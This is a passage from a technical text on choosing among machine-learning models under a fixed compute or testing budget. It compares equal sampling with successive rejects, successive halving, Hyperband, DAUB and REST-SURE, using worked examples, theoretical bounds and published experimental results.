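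*Admissibility of Completely Randomized Trials* (Imbens, Qin and Wager, 2025) proves that, with three or more arms and normally distributed outcomes of equal variance, an adaptive method can improve on equal sampling whatever the arms' true means. The paper's simplest method samples all K arms equally for slightly more than K/(2(K − 1)) of the budget, drops the arm with the worst average, and divides the remaining pulls equally among the others. The first stage takes just over three quarters of the budget for three arms and just over five ninths for ten. The best arm is dropped only if it does worse than all the others, which is much less likely than doing worse than just one of them. Dropping the worst arm leaves more pulls for comparing the closer contenders.

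Imbens and colleagues also simulated the method with four arms, using data from an experiment on charitable giving in which 98% of people gave nothing. With small budgets it was about as accurate as equal sampling, and its error fell faster as the budget grew. But Successive Rejects, a well-known rule that also drops arms one by one, can do slightly worse than equal sampling. When three arms have success rates of 50%, 30% and 30%, it needs about 1% more pulls for the same probability of error, according to Wang and colleagues.

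There is also a limit to what adaptive rules can achieve with many arms. Degenne showed that equal sampling needs at most K times the budget of the best fixed split to reach the same probability of error. The argument is short: the best split can't give any arm more than the whole budget, and equal sampling gives every arm a K-th of it. Goldberger (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification*, proved that for K ≥ 3, every rule that eventually finds the best arm on all problems needs, on some of them, at least

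1 + Σ 1/(1 + √(j − 1))², summed over j = 3 to K

times the budget of the best fixed split. This factor is 1.17 for three arms and 1.80 for ten, and it always exceeds 1 + log(K)/8. Degenne had proved that some such loss is unavoidable for normally distributed outcomes only for about 380 billion arms or more. Earlier still, Carpentier and Locatelli (2016), in *Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem*, had found a cost of order log K for not knowing how hard the problem is.

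For some questions, equal sampling gives the best possible guarantee. Suppose the group only wants to know whether any candidate has an error rate below 10%. If exactly one does, someone who already knew its identity could test it alone. A rule without that knowledge has to test them all, and Degenne showed that no rule can guarantee a factor smaller than K for questions of this type.

All these results concern only the choice of arm, but in model selection the chosen model also benefits from the training it has received. With two candidates of similar speed, a bandit method can't choose more reliably than an equal split on every problem. It can still produce a better model, because the winner may receive nearly all the budget instead of half, which reduces a penalty of the usual kind by up to 29%.

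### When exhaustive selection is the better choice

Exhaustive selection is the natural choice when the budget is large enough to train every candidate on all the available records, which requires N × Σ(1/n_i) ≤ T. In 1,000 minutes, the hospital group could train all three of its candidates on 4.9 million records. If it had only one million, exhaustive selection would take 203 minutes. A bandit method might finish sooner, but the group would have no more records to train on in the time saved. Agarwal and colleagues likewise consider the classical approach reasonable when the number of samples is the main limitation, and feasible when the dataset is small and has few features.

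Exceeding the budget a little can also be worthwhile if one candidate accounts for most of the training time. Exhaustive selection between the linear model and the network would take 1,200 minutes. The oracle would need 1,000 minutes to train the network alone, so no selection method could save more than 200 minutes if the network is the better model.

Another advantage of exhaustive selection is that every candidate trains on the same records. An unusually difficult sample tends to raise all the losses together, so much of the noise cancels in a comparison. Testing the models on the same patients also reduces noise. Suppose two models have error rates of 15% and 14%, and exactly one of them is wrong on 5% of patients. The variance of the difference between their losses on the same patient is about 0.05. If each model were tested on different patients, the variance would be about 0.25, and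 the comparison would need about five times as many patients for the same precision. A bandit run can also test its final models on the same patients, but its training losses come from different numbers of records.

The bandit method doesn't suit some candidates, such as unrestricted decision trees and big neural networks, because they have no useful complexity penalty. Exhaustive selection can compare them with a held-out test instead.

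Learners that have to start again when the sample grows are also a problem. With a doubling sample, the random forest's last run covers only a quarter to a half of the records that a single run could process, even if the forest gets the whole budget. An equal split among three candidates would give the forest a third of the budget for a single run. For such learners, the bandit has little or no advantage unless there are more than three candidates. Exhaustive selection also avoids the repeated runs, and it lets the group train the candidates simultaneously on separate machines, whereas Algorithm 3 must wait for each result before choosing the next candidate.

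## Dropping candidates in stages

The hospital group will use one model and discard the others, so its goal is to minimize simple regret, which is how far the model it keeps falls short of the best candidate. Quanta used on inferior candidates don't directly add to this regret, but they could have gone to the winner. Elimination methods, which are designed for this goal, give all candidates the same amount of training or testing, drop the worst, and divide the remaining budget among the others.

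### Why low cumulative regret can hurt the final choice

Two examples from Bubeck and colleagues show the difference between the two kinds of regret. In a trial on severely ill patients, an inferior treatment harms the people who receive it, so cumulative regret matters. A company testing skin creams before a launch only needs to know which one to sell, and choosing a model is similar because only the final choice matters.

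The two goals conflict in long runs. Suppose that outcomes are 0 or 1 and that a rule's cumulative regret after n rounds is, on every problem, at most a constant times some function ε(n). Bubeck and colleagues proved that for any three or more arms with different success rates below 1, some ordering of the arms gives an expected simple regret of at least

(Δ/2) × e^(−D ε(n))

where Δ is the smallest gap and D depends on the arms. For UCB1, ε(n) is ln n, so the bound is proportional to n^(−D), a power of n. The simple regret of an equal split falls exponentially in n, which is eventually much faster.

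A rule with low cumulative regret can miss the best arm because it quickly stops pulling arms that start badly. Suppose the best arm succeeds half the time, and the rule stops pulling an arm that has only failed after about 2 ln n pulls. For n = 1,000 that is 14 pulls, and the best arm fails on all of them about once in 16,000 runs. Splitting the pulls equally among ten arms would give it 100 pulls, and the probability that all of them fail is about 1 in 10³⁰. A rule could still recommend an arm that has never succeeded, so the proof considers runs in which the worst arm also fails every time. The best and worst arms then have the same record, so the rule has no basis for choosing between them.

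This result matters only for large n. In simulations with 20 arms, Bubeck and colleagues found that UCB had lower simple regret than an equal split at moderate budgets, because the equal split used so many pulls on poor arms. They did not test budgets large enough for the equal split to have lower regret, because both regrets would have been too small to measure. They also found that recommending the arm with the best average worked better than recommending the arm with the most pulls, which is another reason to test the final models on held-out data.

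### Hoeffding races

Elimination is easiest when the models need no further training. In *Hoeffding Races*, Maron and Moore studied learners that store their training examples and predict from the ones most similar to a new case. These learners take almost no time to train, so nearly all the computation goes into testing them.

A race tests every remaining model on one randomly chosen point at a time. After each point, it computes an interval around each model's average error and drops any model whose lower limit is above the lowest upper limit. It stops when one model is left or the points run out. With m models, N test points and a probability p of any interval failing during the race, the margin after s points is

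B × √(ln(2mN/p)/(2s))

where B is the range of possible errors. For 95 models, 972 points, p = 1% and B = 1, the margin is 0.29 after 100 points and 0.093 after all 972. Two models must therefore differ by about 19 percentage points in measured error before the race can separate them, even at the end. Maron and Moore describe this bound as extremely pessimistic.

They ran races on six problems and counted queries, where one query tests one model on one point:

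| Problem | Models at start | Queries without a race | Queries with a race | Saving | Models left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm control | 95 | 92,340 | 15,637 | 83% | 6 |
| Building energy | 189 | 461,916 | 121,400 | 74% | 40 |
| Artificial data with jumps | 95 | 47,500 | 25,144 | 47% | 29 |
| Electricity prices | 95 | 19,950 | 13,119 | 34% | 48 |
| Protein structure | 95 | 471,675 | 349,405 | 26% | 60 |
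| Pool shots | 95 | 24,605 | 22,095 | 10% | 75 |

The model with the lowest error in a full test was always among those left. The savings depended mostly on how much the models differed. On the pool problem, 75 of the 95 models were too similar to separate, so the race saved little.

A race fixes the confidence level and lets the amount of computation vary, which doesn't suit a group with a fixed budget. It may also end with dozens of models remaining. Its confidence intervals apply only to models in their current state, so it isn't safe to use them to drop a model that is still in training.

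### Successive rejects

Audibert, Bubeck and Munos (2010), in *Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits*, start from a fixed budget instead. Their method, successive rejects, has K − 1 stages and drops the arm with the lowest average reward after each one. By the end of stage k, every remaining arm has received

n_k = ⌈(T − K)/(L × (K + 1 − k))⌉ pulls, where L = ½ + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K

For 16 arms and 1,600 pulls, L is 2.88. Every arm gets 35 pulls before the first elimination, and the last two get 275 each in total. With two arms, the method splits the pulls equally.

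The analysis bounds the probability of returning the wrong arm. For rewards between 0 and 1, the expected simple regret is at most this probability and at least this probability times the smallest gap. The upper bound can be very loose, because a wrong choice adds little regret when the gaps are small. *Revisiting Simple Regret*, a 2022 paper on returning a good arm rather than the best one, treats simple regret as the least understood measure in this field.

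How hard a problem is depends on the gaps. Number the arms from best to worst, and let Δ_i be the gap of arm i, with Δ_1 set equal to Δ_2. Audibert and colleagues define two measures:

H₁ = Σ 1/Δ_i² and H₂ = max over i of i/Δ_i²

They differ by at most a factor of ln(2K). For successive rejects,

P(wrong arm) ≤ (K(K − 1)/2) × exp(−(T − K)/(L × H₂))

To see why, suppose the best arm is dropped at the end of stage k. Only k − 1 arms were dropped earlier, so at least one of the k worst arms remains, and its average must be at least as high as the best arm's. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability of this for a given arm with gap Δ, after n_k pulls of each arm, is at most exp(−n_kΔ²). The stage lengths keep n_kΔ² at or above (T − K)/(L H₂) for the k worst arms in every stage. Summing the probabilities over these arms and over all stages gives the factor K(K − 1)/2.

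Suppose one of 16 arms is the best, another is 5 percentage points worse, and the other 14 are 20 points worse than the best. H₂ is then 800. If we add up the individual Hoeffding terms, successive rejects needs about 7,400 pulls to bring the bound on the error probability to 5%. An equal split needs about 19,200 because it gives each of the 14 worst arms as many pulls as each of the top two. If all 15 other arms were only 5 points worse than the best, H₂ would be 6,400 and dropping arms early would save much less.

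Audibert and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the error probability. It is at least about exp(−cT/H₂) for some assignment of the success rates to the arms, even if the rule knows all the rates but not which arm has which. Here c depends on how close the rates are to 0 or 1. This exponent differs from the one in the upper bound for successive rejects by a factor of about log K. Carpentier and Locatelli (2016) closed the gap by showing that every rule has an error probability of at least about exp(−cT/(H₁ log K)) on some problem, for a constant c. Successive rejects is therefore optimal in the worst case, up to constants.

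An index rule can achieve a similar guarantee if it explores far more than UCB1. In the same paper, Audibert and colleagues analyse UCB-E, which pulls the arm with the highest value of average reward + √(a/s), where s is the arm's number of pulls. Unlike successive rejects, UCB-E requires the user to set a parameter, a. The best guarantee requires a to be proportional to T/H₁, but the user doesn't know H₁. If the user estimates H₁ during the run and the estimate is too high, the rule explores too little and may abandon the best arm after an unlucky start.

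### Successive halving

With hundreds of candidates, successive rejects has hundreds of stages. Successive halving, which Karnin, Koren and Somekh proposed in 2013, has only about log₂K stages for K candidates. It divides the budget equally among the stages and each stage's share equally among the remaining candidates, and it drops the worse half at the end of each stage.

With 16 candidates and 1,600 quanta, there are four stages of 400 quanta:

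| Stage | Candidates | New quanta for each | Total for each so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 | 8 | 50 | 75 |
| 3 | 4 | 100 | 175 |
| 4 | 2 | 200 | 375 |

The winner receives 25 + 50 + 100 + 200 = 375 quanta, compared with 100 under an equal split. If its penalty shrinks like 1/√n, it is about half what it would be under an equal split. The eight candidates dropped first use 200 quanta in total.

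For ordinary arms, Karnin and colleagues proved that the probability of returning the wrong one is at most

3 log₂K × exp(−T/(8 H₂ log₂K))

The exponent has the same form as for successive rejects, with log₂K in place of L, but a less favourable constant. The factor multiplying the exponential grows much more slowly with K, because the best arm is eliminated only if at least half of the remaining arms do better.

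### Assuming only that training converges

These error bounds assume that pulling an arm doesn't change it. In *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2015), Jamieson and Talwalkar applied successive halving to models in training. Each pull is a fixed number of training steps, and the loss is the model's current loss on held-out data. They assume only that each candidate's loss eventually settles at some final value. The loss may rise and fall before then, and the user doesn't need to know how fast it converges.

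Suppose two candidates would finish with errors of 14% and 9%, a difference of 5 points. Once each stays within 2.5 points of its final error, the better one is ahead. In the earlier example, the linear model was 0.5 points from its final error, but the network was still 7 points away, so their order at that time was weak evidence of which would finish better.

To turn this into a budget, number the candidates from best to worst by final loss. Let t_i be the number of quanta after which every candidate stays within half of candidate i's gap of its own final loss. Successive halving returns the best candidate if the budget exceeds

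2⌈log₂K⌉ × max over i ≥ 2 of i × (1 + t_i)

An equal split needs a budget of K × t_2 in the worst case, because it trains every candidate long enough to separate the closest two. Jamieson and Talwalkar work out an example in which the final losses are evenly spaced and the gap between each candidate's current and final loss shrinks roughly like 1/t. In this example, the budget guaranteed to be enough for successive halving is 4⌈log₂K⌉/K times the equal split's. This is a 25th of the equal split's budget for 1,000 candidates, but the two budgets are the same for 16.

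The user can't check whether the budget is large enough, because the t_i are unknown. Without a known rate of convergence, no method can prove that a candidate is the best or rule one out, since a candidate with a high loss might still improve. Agarwal and colleagues avoid this difficulty by requiring a complexity penalty for every class. Jamieson and Talwalkar reply that such a method is only as good as its penalties, which are hard to calculate. Successive halving doesn't use penalties, and it benefits from fast convergence even when the rate is unknown.

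Successive halving also has a guarantee for budgets that are too small. If g(t) is the largest distance from its final loss that any candidate can have after t quanta or more, successive halving returns a candidate whose final loss is at most 2⌈log₂K⌉ × g(T/(K⌈log₂K⌉)) above the best. The equal split's bound is 2g(T/K). In the example with 16 candidates, these bounds are 8g(25) and 2g(100). If g shrinks like 1/√t, the bound for successive halving is eight times as large, because the method may drop the best candidate after 25 quanta.

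Jamieson and Talwalkar tested successive halving on different settings of the same learner. With 100 settings of a kernel classifier, it reached the same low error more than ten times faster than successive rejects or an equal split of the budget. With 64 settings of a film recommendation model, the equal split took two to eight times as long as the elimination methods.

Part of the elimination methods' advantage came from testing the models less often. With K candidates, successive halving measures about 2K held-out losses and successive rejects measures K(K + 1)/2, while a typical index rule measures one per quantum. For 16 candidates and 1,600 quanta, that is about 33, 136 and 1,600 measurements. In an experiment with ten settings of a linear regression, two index rules needed the fewest training steps, but the elimination methods took less time overall.

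### Hyperband and the time of the first cut

Successive halving requires the user to choose how many candidates to start with. With a fixed budget, starting with more candidates means training each one less before the first cut. This works well if poor candidates can be identified early; otherwise, it is better to train fewer candidates for longer. *Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2018) therefore tries several starting numbers.

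Hyperband calls each run of successive halving a bracket. Every bracket draws its own random candidates and, with the default setting, keeps about a third of them after each stage. If the longest training run is 81 passes over the data, the schedule is:

| Bracket | Starting candidates | Passes before the first cut | Later stages (candidates × total passes for each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 1 | 27 × 3, 9 × 9, 3 × 27, 1 × 81 |
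| 2 | 27 | 3 | 9 × 9, 3 × 27, 1 × 81 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 3 × 27, 1 × 81 |
| 4 | 6 | 27 | 2 × 81 |
| 5 | 5 | 81 (no cut) | none |

Bracket 5 is a plain random search that trains every candidate in full. It protects against problems where results from short runs are misleading, but running all the brackets takes roughly five times the computation of running one. Li and colleagues prove that Hyperband needs only a logarithmic factor more computation than successive halving with the best starting number of candidates.

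In Li and colleagues' experiments with neural networks for image recognition, Hyperband was more than 20 times faster than random search. On a kernel classifier, it found a good configuration in about 20 minutes, while competing methods, on average, had not matched it after 12 hours. In most of these experiments, repeating only the bracket with the earliest cuts did even better, so the protection against cutting too early was unnecessary, although the researchers couldn't have known that beforehand.

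Another experiment, closer to the hospital group's problem, searched over 15 kinds of classifier and many ways of preparing the data. Across 117 datasets, with one hour per search, Hyperband had slightly lower test error than random search, but random search with twice the time beat every other method. Nearly all the differences from ordinary random search were within half a percentage point. Many datasets were so small that starting a run took longer than the training time saved, and on large ones the hour allowed only a few configurations. Hyperband had the best average rank on the 21 datasets where training on an eighth of the data was at least three times faster.

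When the list of model classes is fixed, the user only has to choose when to make the first cut. The user could run successive halving twice, once with a short first stage and again with a longer one, reusing the saved models. If both runs keep the same class, the early cut probably did no harm.

### When the models are already trained

Companies increasingly choose among language models that another company has trained. Testing such a model on one question costs money but doesn't change the model, so this is an ordinary bandit problem. There is no complexity penalty to estimate, and confidence intervals from held-out data are valid throughout, as in a Hoeffding race.

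Hua, Karne and colleagues (2026) present a software package for this task in *AgentOpt v0.1 Technical Report*. The package also handles systems that use two models, such as a planner that divides up a question and a solver that searches for the answer. Each pair of models is one candidate, so nine models give 81. Hua and colleagues tested nine models on four benchmarks with about 200 questions each: science questions (GPQA Diamond), use of software tools (BFCL), questions that require several searches (HotpotQA) and mathematics (MathQA).

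The package includes ten selection methods. One is UCB-E, which tests the candidate with the highest index on another batch of questions and stops after a set share of all possible tests. Another, Arm Elimination, tests the remaining candidates on growing batches and drops those whose intervals lie below the leader's, much like a Hoeffding race. Random search tests a random subset of candidates on every question. The table gives the accuracy of the chosen candidate and the total cost, averaged over 50 runs:

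| Benchmark | Candidates | Full test | UCB-E, 20% of tests | Arm Elimination | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 74.75%, $4.71 | 73.87%, $1.79 | 74.10%, $3.57 | 68.57%, $1.73 |
| BFCL | 9 | 70.00%, $84.80 | 69.90%, $26.14 | 69.37%, $74.39 | 67.13%, $31.39 |
| HotpotQA | 81 | 74.27%, $51.90 | 73.54%, $12.49 | 73.19%, $16.92 | 72.25%, $13.37 |
| MathQA | 81 | 98.84%, $123.87 | 98.37%, $35.18 | 98.83%, $51.86 | 98.17%, $31.77 |

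UCB-E saved 62–76% of the cost and lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. Hua and colleagues conclude by recommending Arm Elimination as the most consistent method, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. Random search came within 1.3 points of UCB-E on the benchmarks with 81 candidates, probably because many pairs were nearly as good as the best. With about 200 questions, an accuracy of 74% has a margin of error of about 6 points, so even a full test can't reliably separate candidates this close.

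Arm Elimination saved only 12% on BFCL because three models tied for first place, and confidence intervals can't separate tied models. One of the three, Claude Opus 4.6, cost $60.13 to test in full, while Qwen3 Next 80B, which had the same accuracy, cost $1.90. Both methods count tests rather than dollars, so most of the money goes to expensive candidates that perform well. Someone who pays for each test should consider how many tests a dollar buys, which is about 32 times as many for Qwen3 Next 80B as for Claude Opus 4.6.

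The results also show that a model's general reputation can be misleading. Claude Opus 4.6 was the strongest model overall but the worst planner on HotpotQA, because it usually answered the question itself instead of passing it to the solver. Using Opus in both roles gave 31.71% accuracy. The best pair used the small Ministral 3 8B as planner and Opus as solver. When Hua and colleagues asked a strong language model to recommend a pair from descriptions, the pairs it chose averaged 34.13% accuracy.

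Pairs that share a model are related, and Hua and colleagues tried a version of UCB-E that uses such relations by predicting missing scores from patterns in the observed ones. With 20% of the tests, it reached only 65.29% on HotpotQA, compared with 73.54% for plain UCB-E, so treating the candidates as unrelated was safer here than assuming the wrong structure.

### Elimination or an index rule

Elimination suits users with many machines because the candidates in a stage can train at the same time. In the example with 16 candidates, successive halving on 16 machines takes 375 quanta of time, which is how long the winner trains, although most of the machines are idle in the later stages. An equal split would take 100. Algorithm 3 chooses one candidate at a time, so it would take 1,600 unless the user changed it to choose several at once.

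Elimination is also easier to use when the noise is unknown. Successive rejects and successive halving only rank the recorded losses, so measuring length of stay in hours instead of days doesn't change their decisions. An index rule needs κ₂ and a complexity penalty for every class, and either can be badly wrong.

However, a fixed schedule can't take advantage of an easy problem. With 16 candidates, the winner of successive halving gets 23% of the budget even if the other 15 are obviously poor after one quantum, whereas an index rule could give the winner nearly all of it.

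With few candidates, successive halving differs little from an equal split. The earlier example had three classes and 1,000 quanta, and C was the best class. If each class's held-out error is R*_i plus its current penalty, and we round up when halving the number of classes, the first stage gives each class 166 quanta and drops A. B and C then get 250 more each and finish with 416. Successive halving selects C, with an error of 18.92% against 18.98% for B, but a little noise could reverse that difference. The equal split chose B, and Algorithm 3 gave C 949 quanta.

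The main danger of elimination is that it permanently drops candidates that improve slowly at first, whereas an index rule can return to a neglected candidate. Successive halving would drop the network at 16% error, before it could reach 9%. Complex models are most at risk, because they need the most samples and often process the fewest per quantum. Li and colleagues give a related example: the best maximum depth for a random forest rises with the amount of data, so a test on a small sample favours shallow trees that deeper ones will outperform on more data.

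A longer first stage reduces the risk of dropping the best class too early. The user can also drop only the worst candidate at each stage, since the best class is less likely to rank last than to rank in the bottom half. Saving the dropped models takes only disk space and lets the user resume training them if the winner performs poorly. If early losses follow a predictable curve, the user can compare projected final losses instead of current ones.

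## Candidates whose ranking changes as they train

Two learning curves cross when the candidate that does worse after a little training does better after a lot. The earlier classes B and C are an example if we treat their penalised risks as expected losses, which are 0.18 + 0.2/√τ for B and 0.15 + 0.8/√τ for C after τ quanta each. These curves cross at 400 quanta. After 100 quanta each, the answer depends on which number the selector looks at:

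| | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all losses so far | 21.7% | 29.9% |
| Current loss | 20.0% | 23.0% |
| Loss after 1,000 quanta | 18.6% | 17.5% |

### Why averages of past losses fail

UCB1 relies on each arm's average over all its pulls. For a candidate in training, that average includes the losses of earlier versions of the model, which inflate it most for the candidates that have improved most. In the example, C's average doesn't fall below B's until each has had about 1,540 quanta, nearly four times as many as the curves themselves take to cross.

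Mussi, Montenegro and colleagues (2024), in *Best Arm Identification for Stochastic Rising Bandits*, compared models trained on 50,000 film reviews, using eleven budgets between 500 and 30,000 rounds. One model was the best choice for the two smallest budgets, and another was the best for the remaining nine. UCB-E, which judges each model by the average of all its results, chose the first model at every budget. So did dividing the rounds equally among the models and picking the one with the highest overall average.

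Replacing the average with the current loss helps, but C still trails on current loss until 400 quanta, so the selector needs a forecast of future loss. Algorithm 3 of Agarwal and colleagues derives this forecast from the complexity penalty. When no usable penalty exists, the forecast has to come from the learning curve.

### DAUB: extending the latest slope

Sabharwal and colleagues look for the learner that would be most accurate after training on all N available examples. Their method is DAUB, short for "Data Allocation using Upper Bounds":

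1. Train every learner on b, br and br² examples, where r is a growth factor above 1. Record its accuracy on those examples and on a held-out validation set.
2. Give each learner an upper bound on its final accuracy, which is the smaller of its training accuracy and f(n) + (N − n)f′(n). Here f(n) is its latest validation accuracy, and f′(n) is the slope of the straight line that best fits its last three validation results.
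3. Retrain the learner with the highest bound on r times as many examples as before, up to N, and update its bound.
4. Stop when one learner has trained on all N examples, and return it.

If a learner's validation accuracy falls from one sample size to the next, DAUB treats the fall as noise and replaces both values with their average.

The projected bound assumes that more data never lowers expected accuracy and that each further example adds no more than the one before. The remaining N − n examples can therefore add at most (N − n)f′(n), so the projected line never ends below the learner's true final accuracy.

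Suppose the linear model and the network reached their earlier errors of 14.5% and 16% on 10,000 of N = 40,000 examples, that r is 2, and that we draw the line through the last two results only. The linear model's validation accuracy rose from 85% at 5,000 examples to 85.5% at 10,000. Its line reaches 88.5% at N, but its training accuracy is 87%, so its bound is 87%. The network's validation accuracy rose from 80% to 84%. Its line reaches 108%, so its training accuracy of 95% becomes its bound. Because the network has the higher bound, DAUB doubles its sample to 20,000. If the network then has 87% validation accuracy and 94% training accuracy, its bound is 87 + 20,000 × 3/10,000 = 93%. That is still the higher bound, so DAUB trains the network on all 40,000 examples and stops. A selector that used only held-out intervals would have stayed with the linear model.

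### How much DAUB can waste on inferior learners

The theory covers a noise-free version of DAUB that is given each learner's true expected accuracy at the training-set sizes it has tried. Let f* be the best final accuracy of any learner. The best learner's upper bound never drops below f*, so DAUB stops training any other learner once its upper bound is below f*.

Suppose a learner's final accuracy is at least Δ below f*. Once its slope has fallen to Δ/N, at sample size n_Δ, the remaining examples can add less than Δ, so its bound is below f*. Because samples grow by a factor of r, the learner never trains on r × n_Δ examples or more. Including the repeated runs, its training takes at most r/(r − 1) times as much computation as one run on r × n_Δ examples.

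Suppose a learner's accuracy after n training examples is always 1/√n below its limit, and it finishes 2 percentage points behind the best learner. The slope of its learning curve is 1/(2n^1.5), and setting this equal to 0.02/N gives n_Δ = (25N)^(2/3). For N = 100,000, n_Δ is about 18,000 examples, or 18% of the data. For N = 10 million, it is about 400,000, or 4%.

The share shrinks for every curve with diminishing returns. If the slope fell only as fast as 1/n, the gains would add up without limit, but accuracy can't exceed 1. The slope must therefore eventually fall faster than 1/n, while the threshold Δ/N falls in proportion to 1/N. This leads to the regret theorem. As N grows, the compute spent on the inferior learners becomes a vanishing fraction of what training them in full would take, and the selected learner uses at most as much compute as r/(r − 1) full runs. The theorem assumes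 that each inferior learner's slope has fallen to Δ/N by the end of the data. For the wasted compute to be small relative to the selected learner's, the inferior learners must also not be much slower to train, because a small fraction of a very slow learner's full run can still exceed the selected learner's whole run.

Sabharwal and colleagues also prove that no rule can do much better. Any rule that guarantees a choice within Δ of the best must, on some problem, train an inferior learner on more than 0.62 × n_Δ examples. Their proof uses two curves that are identical up to that point, after which one levels off and the other keeps rising.

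DAUB has an advantage over elimination methods because it suspends learners instead of dropping them. A learner can be dropped safely only when its upper bound is below an accuracy that another learner has already reached, and early in the run that accuracy can be far below f*. DAUB can stop training the learner sooner because it can return to it if the leading learners do worse than expected.

DAUB's stopping rule has a weakness, though, because it returns the first learner to use all the data without rechecking the other bounds. In the noise-free version, a learner Δ worse than the best can be returned only if its slope is still above Δ/N after N/r examples. This is more likely on small datasets, where learning curves are still steep at the end.

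### DAUB against full training

The experiments used 41 classifiers, including decision trees, support vector machines, logistic regression and neural networks. On each of six datasets, Sabharwal and colleagues compared DAUB with training every classifier on all 38,500 examples:

| Dataset | Full training, seconds | DAUB, seconds | Speed-up | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buzz (social media) | 56,519 | 5,872 | 10× | 0.0% |
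| Cover Type (forestry) | 43,578 | 3,848 | 11× | 1.1% |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 49,905 | 2,001 | 25× | 0.0% |
| Million Songs (music) | 115,911 | 17,208 | 7× | 0.6% |
| SUSY (particle physics) | 26,438 | 837 | 31× | 0.9% |
| Vehicle Sensing | 68,139 | 5,603 | 12× | 0.0% |

The average speed-up was 16-fold, and the average loss was 0.4%. On HIGGS, DAUB cut the number of training examples by a factor of only 4, from 1,578,000 to 372,000. Training time fell by a much larger factor because the classifiers whose training time grows faster than their sample size got very little data. Most classifiers received 2,500 examples or fewer. Only four received more than 10,000, and all four finished within 1.5% of the best.

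On HIGGS, several classifiers were initially ahead of the eventual winner, a rotation forest, which is an ensemble of decision trees. One of them, LADTree, led it until 5,000 examples and then levelled off. A selector that compared accuracies at 4,000 examples would have picked the wrong classifier.

A harder test used an artificial dataset in which the label depended on whether an odd or even number of five hidden features were switched on. Eleven other features were irrelevant. DAUB took 397 seconds instead of 5,939 and chose one of the top three classifiers, with a loss of 0.3%.

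These speed-ups come from having 41 candidates. With three equally slow candidates, skipping two can save at most two thirds of the time. If the winner has to be retrained from scratch at every sample size, the repeated runs can cancel that saving.

DAUB also has no budget, so it runs until one learner has used all the data, however long that takes. A simple fix is to replace N with the number of records each candidate could process in the time available, so that a slow learner's line ends sooner.

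### Counting the training that the winner missed

Under a fixed budget, every quantum of exploration is one that the winner doesn't get. Cella, Gentile and Pontil (2020), in *Online Model Selection*, build this into their measure of regret. They treat each candidate as a "rested" arm, meaning one that changes only when someone pulls it. Its expected loss after τ quanta is

μ_i(τ) = α_i/τ^ρ + β_i

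where β_i is the loss it would reach with unlimited training and α_i/τ^ρ is what training has yet to remove. The selector knows the exponent ρ, which is the same for every candidate, but not α_i or β_i. B and C have this form with ρ = ½.

The best candidate is the one with the lowest loss after all T quanta. If the selector returns a candidate that has had τ_out quanta, the regret is

μ_out(τ_out) − μ_best(T)

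A method can therefore choose the right candidate and still have regret. If it splits 1,000 quanta equally between B and C, C finishes at 18.6% instead of the 17.5% it could have reached, a regret of about 1 point.

Sometimes the selector should return a candidate that would lose to another if both were fully trained. Suppose it identifies C as the better candidate after spending 600 of its 1,000 quanta on B. Spending the remaining 400 on C, which is untrained, would bring C's error to 19.0%, while spending them on B would bring B's to 18.6%. C needs about 485 quanta to beat a fully trained B, so if it is still untrained after round 515, the group should finish training B and keep it. This is a practical reason to return the candidate with the most quanta, as Algorithm 3 does.

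For the same reason, the selector should sometimes stop exploring before it knows which candidate is best. Suppose two candidates both have C's α of 0.8, and their losses always differ by 0.5 points. Picking one blindly and giving it all 1,000 quanta raises the final loss by at most 0.5 points over the best choice. Splitting the budget equally raises it by about 1 point, even if the selector then identifies the better candidate, because that candidate has trained for only 500 quanta.

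However, stopping exploration as soon as one candidate shows clear improvement is a mistake. Cella and colleagues give the example of one candidate with a constant loss and another whose loss falls towards that constant from above. It may soon be clear that the second will improve, long before it is clear that its loss will stay above the constant. A selector that commits to the second candidate in the meantime returns the worse one. Exploring for longer would not have worsened the result here, because the constant candidate does not improve with training.

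### The two-arm lower bound

Cella and colleagues then ask how small the regret can be with two candidates. Candidate 1 has the loss α/τ^ρ + β. Candidate 2 is always worse by Δ in one problem and always better by Δ in the other. Their Theorem 1 states that every policy has, in at least one of these problems, an expected regret of at least

α × (1/(T − τ_sub)^ρ − 1/T^ρ)

where τ_sub is the number of quanta that go to the candidate it doesn't return. This is the smallest whole number τ above the minimum of three quantities:

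- T/2, which is an equal split;
- log T/(CΔ²), roughly the number of quanta needed to tell the candidates apart, where C is larger when the measured losses are less noisy;
- (log T/(Cα²)) × (T − τ − 1)^(2ρ + 2), roughly the number needed to detect that one more round of exploration would raise the final loss.

Suppose T = 1,000, α = 0.8, ρ = ½ and C = 300. This value of C corresponds to normally distributed noise of about 4 points in each measured loss. For a gap of 2 points, τ_sub is 58 and the lower bound is 0.08 points. For a gap of 0.5 points, telling the candidates apart would take about 920 quanta. This exceeds T/2 = 500, so T/2 is the minimum and the bound is 1.05 points.

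But that last figure can't be right for every policy, since picking one candidate blindly loses at most 0.5 points. The proof considers only policies that return the better candidate, so the theorem holds only for them. The third quantity should have covered early stopping, but at these settings it is in the millions or more for any τ up to T/2, so it has no effect. The bound is informative when the gap is large enough to be worth detecting, but for near ties, comparing Δ with the lost training is a better guide.

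### REST-SURE

The method that Cella and colleagues propose, REST-SURE, fits a curve to each candidate and compares the forecasts. After 2τ quanta, it averages the losses from the first τ quanta and from the last τ. Let X₁ and X₂ be these averages, and let S₁ and S₂ be the averages of 1/s^ρ over the same quanta. Then

α ≈ (X₁ − X₂)/(S₁ − S₂) and β ≈ X₁ − αS₁

For C after 100 quanta, the first half averages 35.4% and the second 24.3%. With S₁ = 0.255 and S₂ = 0.117, this gives α = 0.80 and β = 0.15. The forecast for 1,000 quanta is 17.5%, which is correct because this example has no noise.

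In each round, REST-SURE gives one quantum to every remaining candidate. It drops a candidate if, at every amount of training still within reach, some other candidate has a forecast lower by more than twice the margin of error. It stops exploring in either of two cases:

- One candidate's forecast for the most training it could still receive is lower than all the others by more than twice the margin.
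- Another round of exploration would raise the lowest loss still within reach by more than twice the margin.

All the remaining quanta then go to the candidate with the lowest forecast.

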